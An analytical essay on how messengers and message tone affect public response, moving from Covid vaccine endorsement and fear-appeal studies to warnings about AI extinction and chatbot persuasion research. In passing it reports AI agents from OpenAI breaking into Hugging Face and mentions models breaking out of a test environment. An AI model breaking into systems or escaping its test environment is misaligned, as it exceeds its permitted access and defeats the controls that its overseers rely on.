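*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports ten experiments with 85,191 Americans. In October 2020, before there was a Covid-19 vaccine, the researchers described a safe and free one to almost 15,000 people and varied who had endorsed it. About two-thirds of the people who read of no endorser said they would probably get it. Trump's endorsement lowered that share by 9.2 percentage points overall, though it made strong Republicans more willing. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, then the government's best-known expert on infectious disease, raised the share by 5.5 points and had similar effects in both parties.

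In April 2021, the researchers repeated the experiment with 7,249 people who were still unvaccinated, and this time no endorser, including Fauci, clearly raised intentions to get vaccinated. President Biden's endorsement lowered them by 9.7 points and former President Obama's by 10.9, and intentions fell among unvaccinated Democrats too. The first sample consisted of different people and included the many Americans who were keen to get vaccinated, so the change doesn't show that Fauci lost influence over any particular person.

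Pink's and Robertson's teams studied only Republicans or Trump voters, the people most likely to listen to Trump. Their findings are compatible with the October 2020 results, but less so with the April 2021 results. The format may matter, since Robertson's participants watched Trump make the case himself, while Baxter-King's only read his name in a description.

Official bodies did better than politicians. When Baxter-King's team asked about masks in June 2021, some respondents saw the words "Following CDC recommendations", referring to the US government's public health agency, beside one of the answers. The label raised support for that answer from about 24% to 30%, equally among Republicans and Democrats. In September, when the agency's advice had changed and 68% of people already agreed with it, the same label added 1.5 points.

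All of these experiments measured what people said they would do or support, whereas Larsen and colleagues measured vaccinations. They made a 27-second advertisement from news clips in which Trump recommended the vaccine, mostly from Fox News, whose presenters had often been sceptical of it. In October 2021 they spent nearly $100,000 showing it on YouTube in 1,014 counties, chosen at random from Trump-leaning counties where fewer than half of the residents were vaccinated. The advertisement ran 11.6 million times and reached 6 million viewers, who had to watch the first five seconds. The researchers then compared official vaccination counts in these counties with those in similar counties that weren't part of the campaign.

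The campaign led to an estimated 103 more vaccinations per county on average, or about 104,000 in all. At roughly a dollar each, this would be very cheap. But the 95% range is wide, from about 52 fewer vaccinations per county to 257 more (103 ± 1.96 × 79). Larsen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.097, which counts only chance increases because they assumed the campaign could not reduce vaccinations. Endorsements often put people off in Baxter-King's results, which makes that assumption doubtful. Counting chance changes in both directions roughly doubles the p-value to 0.19. The effect was smaller and less certain still when the researchers measured the share of residents vaccinated and gave larger counties more weight.

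The total also seems high for an advertisement, because it would mean that one in 58 viewers got vaccinated because of it. Viewers watched the advertisement to the end only 12% of the time, and some must have been vaccinated already. Larsen and colleagues themselves say that advertisements usually have tiny effects on behaviour. The true effect is probably positive but well below the headline estimate.

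Even if the campaign worked, Trump may not have been the reason. The researchers didn't test a second advertisement with a different speaker, and they acknowledge that theirs may simply have been a good advertisement. The effect was concentrated in the less Trump-leaning half of the counties, where the share of residents vaccinated rose by 1.8 points more than in the other half. If people were following Trump because he was their leader, his strongest counties should have responded most. Larsen and colleagues suggest that social pressure against the vaccine was also strongest in those counties. Conservative crowds had booed Trump that autumn when he spoke in favour of it.

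### Trust and politics in AI

AI companies supply many of the best-known warnings about AI, but most Americans don't trust the people who run them. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45% had none at all and 29% had "not so much"), 21% had some, and 3% had a lot.

The pandemic experiments suggest that warnings will spread more evenly if people don't associate them with a party. Concern about AI extinction has become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

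Other surveys found smaller gaps or none, though they asked about different things. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were worried that some technology, not necessarily AI, would end humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in the Politico poll of September 2026, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of politics in October 2025, using a score that combined worries about many kinds of AI harm. Comparing liberals with conservatives also leaves out moderates, who make up much of both parties, so it will usually show a wider gap than comparing people by party or vote.

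Liberals may have followed the lead of politicians and commentators they trust, as the Republicans in Pink's study seem to have done. They may also have come to see AI companies as allies of a Republican government. The polls can't distinguish these explanations. They also can't show whether individuals changed their minds, because someone who called themselves a moderate in 2023 may call themselves a liberal now.

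A well-known conservative who warns about AI extinction would have more people left to persuade than a well-known Democrat, who would be speaking mainly to people who are already worried. The vaccine experiments suggest that conservatives would also be more willing to listen to a fellow conservative, while a Democrat might put them off.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. About an hour and a half later, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied that Coxon was right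 and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

Others joined in over the next day. The table draws on VandeHei and Allen's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) and the posts collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

| Speaker | Position | Claim | Probability given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | Had just left Anthropic | AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | None |
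| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic, alignment science lead | AI could kill all humans | More than 10% within the next decade |
| Samuel Marks | Anthropic, leads an oversight research team | AI could cause extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years | None |
| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI, technical staff | AI could go badly for humanity in several ways | Said he didn't know |
| Anna Wang | Anthropic, technical staff | No viable scientific plan exists for the risks of self-improving AI | None |
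| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June | Many researchers believe their work could kill everyone | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Computer scientist, not on a company's staff | A 10% chance of extinction is a reasonable estimate | 10% |

Hubinger was the only company employee in the table who gave a number, though later accounts often gave the impression that AI company staff in general had put the risk at 10%. The others agreed that AI could kill everyone or go very badly, which someone who puts the chance at 1% could also say. The dates also differ, since Coxon's "end of the decade" is about 2030 and Hubinger's next decade runs to 2036.

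Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, points out that an earlier survey of AI researchers had a figure similar to Hubinger's 10%, with a median of 10% for the outcome in which people lose control of advanced AI. Hubinger's claim is considerably stronger because it covers only the death of every human within ten years, while the survey question also counted permanent disempowerment and had no such deadline.

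Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before and attracted much less attention. One difference, Nolan writes, is that senior people still at the company publicly agreed this time. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also credits Hubinger's reply with making the story far more explosive. Coxon's announcement got over 110 million views on X within about a day, although X counts how often a post appears on a screen, not how many people read it.

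### Polls before and after

YouGov has asked Americans several times, in the same words, how concerned they are that AI might wipe out humanity. On 3 April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov 2023). In May, AI scientists and company heads published their one-sentence statement on extinction. On 20 November, 43% of 1,989 adults were very or somewhat concerned. If the statement raised concern, the rise had either disappeared within six months or was too small to outweigh whatever else was lowering concern.

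By September 2026, concern had risen 19 points among liberals and fallen one point among conservatives, but this comparison starts three years before Coxon resigned. If concern among liberals rose steadily, it grew by about half a point a month, or about three points between March and September 2026. On that trend, polls in both months would have found a three-point rise even if Coxon had never posted anything.

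Quinnipiac's question about AI's effect on daily life has a much closer baseline, from March 2026, but it measures fear of extinction poorly. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) appeared two weeks after the posts. If anxiety was already rising, one would expect a new high with or without the warnings.

Even polls taken the week before and the week after the posts couldn't isolate their effect, because other news would push concern in the same direction and the polls have no control group that missed it. AI agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face in July, and that month more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. A few days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's leaders had said that AI was entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase. A few days after the resignation, Anthropic's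 chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging American companies to cooperate on slowing down.

Comparing people who did and didn't see the posts wouldn't solve the problem either, because people who follow AI researchers on X were probably already more interested in AI. The best available check would be a survey that happened to be in progress on 8 September. Researchers could compare people interviewed just before that evening with people interviewed just after, which would rule out the slow trend and most of the other events as explanations.

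The warnings may also have had less room to change minds than their reach suggests. SmarterArticles reports that in an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov survey, 63% of Americans already thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control.

### Company insiders as messengers

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, but far fewer dismiss their warnings as insincere. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% distrusted the leaders. In the Politico poll reported by Landymore, 26% said the leaders were warning about the risk to humanity as a marketing stunt. If the people in the Politico poll were as distrustful as those in Quinnipiac's, at least 48% of them distrusted the leaders but didn't call their warnings a stunt.

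Distrusting AI companies is consistent with believing their warnings about AI. Omar discounts a garage's claim that he needs new brakes because the garage profits if he believes it. If the garage told him that the brakes it fitted last year might fail, he would have good reason to listen even if he didn't trust it. People often find an admission more convincing when it hurts the person making it. Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless will also find it easy to believe an employee who confirms it.

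A warning about AI might not hurt the company that issues it. VandeHei and Allen note that critics say Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour companies already in the lead. On this view, warning that a product could end the world is a way to promote it. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Anthropic's valuation could have approached $2 trillion.

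Marketing could explain the claim that AI may soon be powerful enough to kill everyone. It doesn't fit Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent AI and isn't clearly on track to get one, which is a strange thing to tell investors weeks before a share sale. Coxon's case is even harder to explain as marketing. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left after four months, though Anthropic's employees must stay for six before they own any of their stock. Drake Thomas, who still works at Anthropic, wrote that he would gladly destroy his own equity for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving. He may well mean it, but unlike Coxon, he hasn't given up his equity.

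What Coxon gave up is evidence of his sincerity, but a sincere person can still be wrong. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) objects that when the head of alignment science at Anthropic says 10%, most non-technical people, including journalists, take it for an expert estimate. Much like Narayanan and Kapoor, he argues that there are no past cases and no forecasting record to base such an estimate on. Hubinger knows far more than the public about what current models can do and how well his team can control them, and he has probably seen models that the public hasn't. But his figure also depends on how governments would react, how an AI could kill people in remote places, and much else that his job doesn't teach him.

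Insiders are therefore well placed to report that their company lacks a plan, or that its models broke out of a test environment, and outsiders can sometimes check such claims. Insiders can also report what their colleagues think, but that is harder to verify. Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. An anonymous staff survey could confirm this, but until one does, the public has to take his word for it. A single insider's estimate of the probability of extinction adds little to surveys of thousands of researchers.

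Researchers could adapt the vaccine experiments to test how much the messenger matters for AI. They could show everyone the same sentence, such as "there is a 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years", and randomly attribute it to a current employee of an AI company, an employee who has resigned and given up stock, a university professor, a Republican senator or a Democratic one. A control group would read the sentence without a name. Detecting a difference of five percentage points between any two groups would take about 1,500 people in each, or roughly 9,000 in all. The researchers should ask separately whether participants think the speaker is sincere and whether they think the speaker is right. If giving up stock made the speaker seem more sincere but didn't change people's own estimates, the public would be distinguishing between sincerity and being right, as Gold does.

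## Frightening messages and the choice of which harm to stress

Anyone who warns about AI also has to decide how frightening to make the warning and which harm to describe. Health campaigners have argued about frightening messages since the 1950s. People who worry about AI disagree about which harm to stress, because some think that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes.

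### Threat and efficacy

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger to get people to act on it. According to Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, people respond to one in two steps. They first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to happen to them, and they ignore the message if the threat seems trivial or remote. Otherwise, they judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works and whether they can take it.

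What they do next depends on how the two judgements compare. A woman who thinks she is at risk of skin cancer and trusts sunscreen to prevent it will buy some. A woman who thinks it is too late for sunscreen to help may stop reading about skin cancer or decide that doctors exaggerate, because that makes her feel better. Witte calls the first response controlling the danger and the second controlling the fear, which leaves the danger unchanged. Witte expects people to switch from the first to the second at a critical point, where the threat starts to outweigh their confidence in the remedy. A campaigner who makes a message scarier without saying more about the remedy can push people past that point.

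People may fail to see that a threat is serious, or they may not know what would protect them from it. In 1988 the US government urged about 80 million households to test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they underestimated the danger and assumed that their own homes had less radon than average. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, European governments told people that their own reactors were safe. But people living near two French nuclear power stations already took the threat seriously. In a poll, 11% of them wanted information on the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened.

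### How well fear appeals work

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled experiments on 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, people who saw the more frightening message were on average 0.29 standard deviations closer to its recommendation than people in the comparison groups. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. The average effect was 0.43 for messages that mentioned efficacy and 0.21 for those that didn't.

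These figures support only part of Witte's model. Messages with efficacy statements had larger effects, but frightening messages without them still worked on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear backfired. Raising fear from moderate to high made no clear difference (−0.05), but only 21 samples allowed that comparison, and the 95% range (−0.34 to 0.24) is consistent with some benefit or some harm.

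The failure to find a backfire is less reassuring for AI than it sounds, because most of the experiments concerned threats with a well-known remedy. A smoker who reads about lung cancer already knows that quitting helps, even if the leaflet doesn't mention it. Witte predicted a backfire among people who believe that nothing will work, and leaving the remedy out of a message does not create that belief.

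*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) analysed 158 comparisons that measured intentions or behaviour. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when they said the recommended step works and 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people they could manage the step made no difference (0.29 with the reassurance, 0.31 without). Only one of the experiments varied the two statements independently, so these are mostly comparisons between different studies on different topics.

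The evidence is weakest on behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and reports generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the 54 studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* argues that fear rarely changes behaviour and that health authorities should describe the benefits of a precaution instead.

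Frightening messages do sometimes change behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect when a message presented the harm as both severe and likely to affect the reader (95% range 0.24 to 0.63). When a message stressed only severity, the effect on behaviour could have been zero (−0.08 to 0.42). A warning about extinction easily conveys severity, but it is much harder to make readers feel personally at risk from an event that most researchers think unlikely and whose timing nobody can predict.

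### Losses and gains in the pandemic

In 2020, Dorison, Coles and colleagues tested the advice to describe benefits instead of harms on 15,929 people in 84 countries (*In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety*, 2022). Everyone read the same four recommendations, such as staying at home and wearing a mask. A random half read that they could protect themselves and others by following the steps, and the other half read that they could endanger themselves and others by not following them. Each version came in three wordings, in case the result depended on a particular phrase.

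| Outcome | Effect of the wording about losses |
|---|---|
| Anxiety (1 to 5) | +0.28 |
| Intention to follow the steps (1 to 7) | +0.03 |
| Support for stronger government measures (1 to 7) | +0.04 |
| Support for leaving decisions to individuals (1 to 7) | +0.01 |
| Share who wanted more information | −1.2 percentage points |

Only the effect on anxiety was clearly different from zero, and it was larger than the difference in anxiety between people who reported exposure to the virus and people who didn't (0.20 points). The results barely varied between countries or wordings.

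Intentions had little room to rise, since the average was already 6.47 out of 7. That can't explain the results for policy, where average support was 5.67 for stronger government measures and 3.46 for leaving decisions to individuals. A better explanation may be that both groups read about the same steps and learned that these would protect them, so efficacy was high in both. More alarming wording added almost nothing but anxiety, but the experiment had no group that saw no message, so it doesn't show that warning people about COVID-19 was useless. It also doesn't support the claim that describing benefits changes behaviour more, because that wording did no better on intentions. The outcome was milder than in the study by Akesson's team, where some people who learned that the virus was more infectious became less willing to keep their distance.

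### Warnings about extinction from AI

In an early trial of AI warnings, the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of threats to humanity, surveyed 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, read a news article or watched a video about the danger, and then estimated it again. The average rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Kestin and Soares measured a similar rise at Harvard, but neither study had a control group.

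The organisation also reports that awareness rose in 40% of participants on average, and in 64% for the best item. It counted people as more aware if they moved AI up a list of likely causes of extinction or added it to the list, and recorded no effect if they moved AI down. The score therefore can't be negative, although some people usually lower their answers after reading an argument, as they did in the AI Impacts poll.

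Johanna, then a master's student at the University of Oxford, ran a better-designed experiment on tone, randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to a control group. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping human control. One focused only on the danger, one highlighted promising efforts to reduce it, and one described the danger first and then the efforts.

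The fearful article raised perceived risk most and the hopeful one least. On a seven-point scale, 2% of the control group and 9% of the fearful article's readers rated the risk of an AI catastrophe that threatens humanity's existence "extremely high". The share of the fearful article's readers who rated it "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. But readers found the fearful article less credible, which partly offset the effect of the fear.

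All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.23 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a smaller difference between hope and fear in either direction. Support for a six-month pause in some AI development rose most after the fearful article, and people who felt hopeful tended to support it less. This makes sense, since someone who has just read that safety work is going well has less reason to want a pause.

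People who thought regulation would be effective were also more likely to support it, as Witte's model predicts. But Johanna measured this belief after people had read the articles and did not vary it, so those who already wanted regulation may simply have said that it works. Each tone also had only one article, so any other difference between the three articles could have caused the results. Lightspeed Grants, a funding programme, paid for part of the study. According to the dissertation's summary, the results should be read cautiously because the study tested many outcomes without firm predictions.

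### Whether extinction warnings distract people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the worry that extinction warnings make people care less about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans but including 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Each group saw five headlines with short introductions on catastrophic risks, present harms or AI's benefits, except for a control group that saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ more in subject than in style.

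Headlines about AI catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points. That last increase could have been due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

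The headlines did not consistently lower ratings of present harms. In the first experiment, people who saw them also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. The best evidence of distraction comes from the second experiment, where people who saw catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms as less serious by 0.42 points out of ten, just short of statistical significance after correction (p = 0.051). The third, larger experiment found a change of 0.11 points in the other direction, well within chance. People in every group of that experiment, including those who had just read about catastrophe, thought present harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

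In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents are much more worried about present risks than future catastrophes. But the main results come from questions about what AI could cause, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be, not about worry. People rated the impact of catastrophic outcomes and present harms about the same, which is odd if they were picturing what a catastrophe would mean. They may have used the top of the scale for anything bad. That would fit studies in which people offered about the same sum to save 2,000 birds as 200,000.

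Separate ratings are a weak test of distraction because people can rate one harm higher without rating another lower. Newspapers, funders and parliaments have to choose between harms because their space, money and time are limited. A committee that devotes its only AI hearing of the year to extinction can't use it to examine hiring software. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms in this way. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the Zurich results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on regulators' attention and funding. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could not have detected such an effect because they studied readers, not institutions.

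### Jobs, children and extinction

Messages about extinction did poorly in a test that made people choose between messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to build public pressure for rules on AI. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. Everyone answered 15 questions, so each person saw each message about three times.

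Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction had a modest score, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and its best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

People may have been rejecting particular sentences rather than whole themes, since three messages are a small sample of what one could say about a theme. One of the mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled down the average for its theme. Without it, the average would have been about zero, meaning that people chose those messages as best and worst equally often. The low score for existential risk could also be partly due to the researchers' wording, although the score was consistent across groups, which suggests that wording doesn't fully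 explain it.

The top score for jobs also needs care, because people who find that message the most compelling may respond by retraining instead of writing to a legislator. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Children's safety may be the better theme for a campaign, since all three messages about it did well and people in both parties care about it.

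Trippenbach and colleagues offer several explanations for why extinction did poorly, including that people defend themselves against reminders of their own death. They say no experiment has tested this for AI, and research on other dangers gives the theory little support. Tannenbaum's team pooled 89 samples in which the message explicitly mentioned death, and none of the team's three predictions from the theory held up. These messages still moved people towards the recommendation, both on the same day (0.16) and more than two weeks later (0.35). Seismic's simpler explanation, that people respond to harms they can picture in their own lives, fits its results better. Weapons of mass destruction could also kill enormous numbers of people, but they did better than existential risk, perhaps because people can picture a bomb or an engineered disease.

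### How a message can raise concern and come last

The four AI studies measured different things, and only two had a control group.

| Study | Run or paid for by | Control group | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | A group that campaigns on threats to humanity | No | Probability estimate and ranking of threats |
| Johanna | An Oxford student, with a grant from Lightspeed Grants | Yes | Perceived risk, policy support, intention to read and talk about AI |
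| Hoes and Gilardi | Political scientists at the University of Zurich | Yes | Ratings of AI's capability, likelihood and impact |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | The Seismic Foundation, with a campaign agency and a think tank | No | Choice of the message most likely to prompt action |

A made-up example shows how the results fit together. Three groups of 1,000 people each read a different message, and a fourth group of the same size reads none. In the group with no message, 50 people write to their legislator, compared with 70 after reading about extinction, 100 after reading about children and 110 after reading about jobs. The extinction message raises the number of people who write by 40%, but it is the least effective of the three. A researcher with a control group would report that extinction messages work, while one who asked people to compare messages would report that they come last.

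Seismic's method would give the same result in this example as in a worse one, where the extinction message puts people off and only 30 write after it. It also can't show that the jobs message works, because one message has to rank first even if none of them achieves much. Trippenbach and colleagues claim that extinction messages fail to mobilise the public, but their test supports only the claim that other messages do better.

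The Oxford study gives some reason to doubt that extinction messages put people off. Readers of the fearful and hopeful articles were somewhat more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and talk to others about the risks. These effects were small, and talking about a risk is easier than writing to a legislator. No study here checked whether people went on to do either of those things.

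Concern can also rise without changing which harm people put first. Catastrophe headlines raised the Zurich participants' ratings of catastrophic risk, yet the participants still thought present harms more likely. If a mother's worry about extinction rises from 2 to 3 out of 10 while her worry about her son's chatbot stays at 7, she will still pick the message about children.

The two organisations that ran studies without control groups got results that suit their strategies. The Existential Risk Observatory wants the public to know about the risk of extinction and found that its chosen articles and videos spread the idea. Seismic argues for campaigning on everyday harms and found that messages about them did best. Both organisations want less risk from advanced AI, so neither had an obvious reason to make the danger look small. But each chose its messages and how to score them, and an outside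 team might have chosen differently.

Seismic's ranking is also more than a year old. Since then, AI agents have broken into Hugging Face, and employees of AI companies have publicly warned that AI could kill everyone. Both could have made extinction easier to picture, and testing the same 18 messages again would show whether they did.

Even if jobs and children still come first, campaigners have to ask what people would be mobilising for. Seismic hopes that anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and liability for developers, all of which could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that such a campaign could instead stall at age limits for chatbots. Parents who win the age limit they wanted may stop campaigning, even though the most capable systems would be as dangerous as before.

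### Efficacy without a personal precaution

Witte's model grew out of health campaigns, where frightened people can usually protect themselves. Elena, in the pandemic example, could cut her own risk of infection by staying at home. Individuals have no similar way to protect themselves from extinction caused by AI. The steps that might prevent it, such as laws, treaties or a halt to some research, require governments or companies to act, and an ordinary person can only put a little pressure on them.

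Efficacy here involves two beliefs, that a policy would reduce the danger and that one's own effort makes the policy more likely. Suppose a law would cut the chance of extinction from 5% to 3%, and one letter raises the chance of the law passing by 1 in 10 million. The letter lowers the writer's own risk of dying by 0.02 / 10,000,000, or two in a billion. It lowers everyone else's risk by the same amount, which across 8 billion people comes to 16 expected lives saved. Someone who thinks only of her own safety therefore has almost no reason to write, but someone who thinks of everybody has a very good one if she believes the numbers.

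Environmental campaigns face a similar problem, because one household's efforts barely change the air it breathes. Bigsby and Albarracín found that fear appeals about the environment and society had an average effect of 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. The lower figure comes from only 11 comparisons, and the campaigns may have differed in other ways. Tannenbaum's team found a larger effect of 0.24 for similar topics, but that estimate included attitudes, which change more easily than behaviour. If AI resembles the environment more than cancer, a frightening article will change opinions more than behaviour.

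Witte's list of responses to fear also fits AI badly. In the 1995 chapter, dreaded and unknown hazards such as reactor accidents arouse a strong sense of threat and little sense of efficacy, so people who live near a reactor are expected to control their fear rather than the danger. Witte's examples of controlling fear include denying the danger, ignoring it and joining angry protests. Anger does not protect anyone from skin cancer, but protest may be one of the few things an ordinary person can do about the danger from a reactor or AI. An experimenter who counted signing an angry petition as avoidance would record the intended result as a failure.

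Bigsby and Albarracín's comparison gives campaigners a modest reason to explain what a law would do and why it might work, and much less reason to assure people that writing to a legislator is easy. The Oxford study's result on regulation points the same way. But campaigners can't honestly promise that a particular law would prevent an AI catastrophe, because nobody has evidence for that comparable to the trial results doctors had for the vaccines. They can still say something true and specific, for example that inspectors already check nuclear sites under international treaties and that governments could apply a similar system to the largest data centres.

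An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same alarming account of extinction and adding such a paragraph for a random half. It should then ask everyone to estimate the risk and offer them a letter to sign. The added paragraph might lower the estimates, as the hopeful article lowered perceived risk relative to the fearful one, but still produce more signatures. In that case, a campaigner who chose the more frightening version would get fewer signatures.

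## Long arguments and conversations

Most of the messages in these experiments took only a few minutes to read, and readers couldn't raise objections. Someone who reads an article about AI extinction and thinks "surely they'd just switch it off" gets no reply. A long talk or a conversation can answer that objection. If longer formats change people's estimates more, the reason could be that people can raise objections, or that they spend more time and learn more.

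### Questioning a chatbot about vaccines

*Information delivered by a chatbot has a positive impact on COVID-19 vaccines* (Altay, Hacquin and colleagues, 2021) tested a chatbot with answers to 51 common questions about the vaccines. Users picked a question from a menu, read the answer and could then pick a follow-up or ask why they should trust the researchers. In late December 2020, the team randomly assigned 701 French people either to use the chatbot for as long as they liked or to read a 93-word text on how vaccines work.

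Half of the chatbot users spent between 5 and 12 minutes on it. Of the 338 people in the chatbot group, 145 had a positive attitude to the vaccines beforehand and 199 did afterwards, while the number who didn't want to be vaccinated fell from 123 to 99. The chatbot did better than the short text, even among the third of participants who had started most hostile.

One to two weeks later, in early January, the chatbot users were no longer keener on the vaccine than the control group, who had read 93 words. Altay and colleagues lean towards thinking that the chatbot's gains lasted and that the control group caught up because the French news was full of the vaccination campaign. The chatbot users could also have returned to their old views before the news raised support in both groups.

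The chatbot gave people far more information than the short text did, so the first result doesn't show that asking questions helped. Brand and Stafford (2022), in *Using dialogues to increase positive attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines*, tested whether choosing the questions makes a difference. They recruited 716 British adults who had said they were against the vaccines or neutral, and gave everyone four question-and-answer dialogues adapted from the French material. A random half chose their four, and a computer picked for the rest. The share refusing the vaccine fell from 53% to 44% overall, and people who chose their own questions changed no more than the others. Of the 93 people who became more willing, only six went straight from "no" to "yes". The experiment had no group that read nothing, so some of the fall may come from asking people twice.

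Newer chatbots can reply to whatever a person types. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested one on 1,297 parents whose children had not been vaccinated against HPV, or who weren't sure whether they had. HPV is a virus that causes cervical and other cancers. One group talked to the chatbot and another read official health material, each for at least three minutes, while a third saw nothing. The chatbot was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating in advance.

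Immediately afterwards, the official material raised parents' intentions to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations compared with seeing nothing. The chatbot raised them by 0.48 in its usual style and by 0.33 when it kept its replies short. After 45 days, only the official material still had an effect (0.17), and no group reported more vaccinations than the control group. Parents were also more likely to quit partway through a chatbot session, and if those parents were the hardest to persuade, the chatbot's real effect was smaller than measured.

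Longer access to a chatbot may have a larger effect. Sehgal and colleagues mention a Chinese trial in which parents who could consult a chatbot for two weeks were much more likely to book or get the vaccine than parents who received nothing. That trial can't show whether a good leaflet would have worked as well.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

Conversation did better in the largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults talked to AI models that tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, shifting opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale instead of about 7. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained. But the conversations lasted nine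 minutes on average, and 200 words take about one minute to read, so the comparison again doesn't separate the effect of being able to reply from the effects of more time and information.

Information seems to matter most for persuasion. Hackenburg's team found that models told to supply facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to people's moral values were less persuasive than those given the plain instruction. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

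In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) examined the parts of a persuasive conversation one at a time. Their 2,193 American participants each named a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it, averaging about 81 out of 100. In one experiment, talking with an AI that argued against the theory lowered confidence by 14.6 points, while chatting about something unrelated lowered it by 1.4. A single message answering the person's own reasons lowered it by 11.8 points, which the researchers estimate was 79% of the conversation's effect.

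In their other experiment, the conversation lowered confidence by 10.9 points, but by only 3.8 when the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned argument. Halving the length of the AI's replies made no clear difference, and neither did warning people that it would try to change their minds. The experiment could easily have missed a difference of less than about six points, so reply length and warnings may still matter somewhat.

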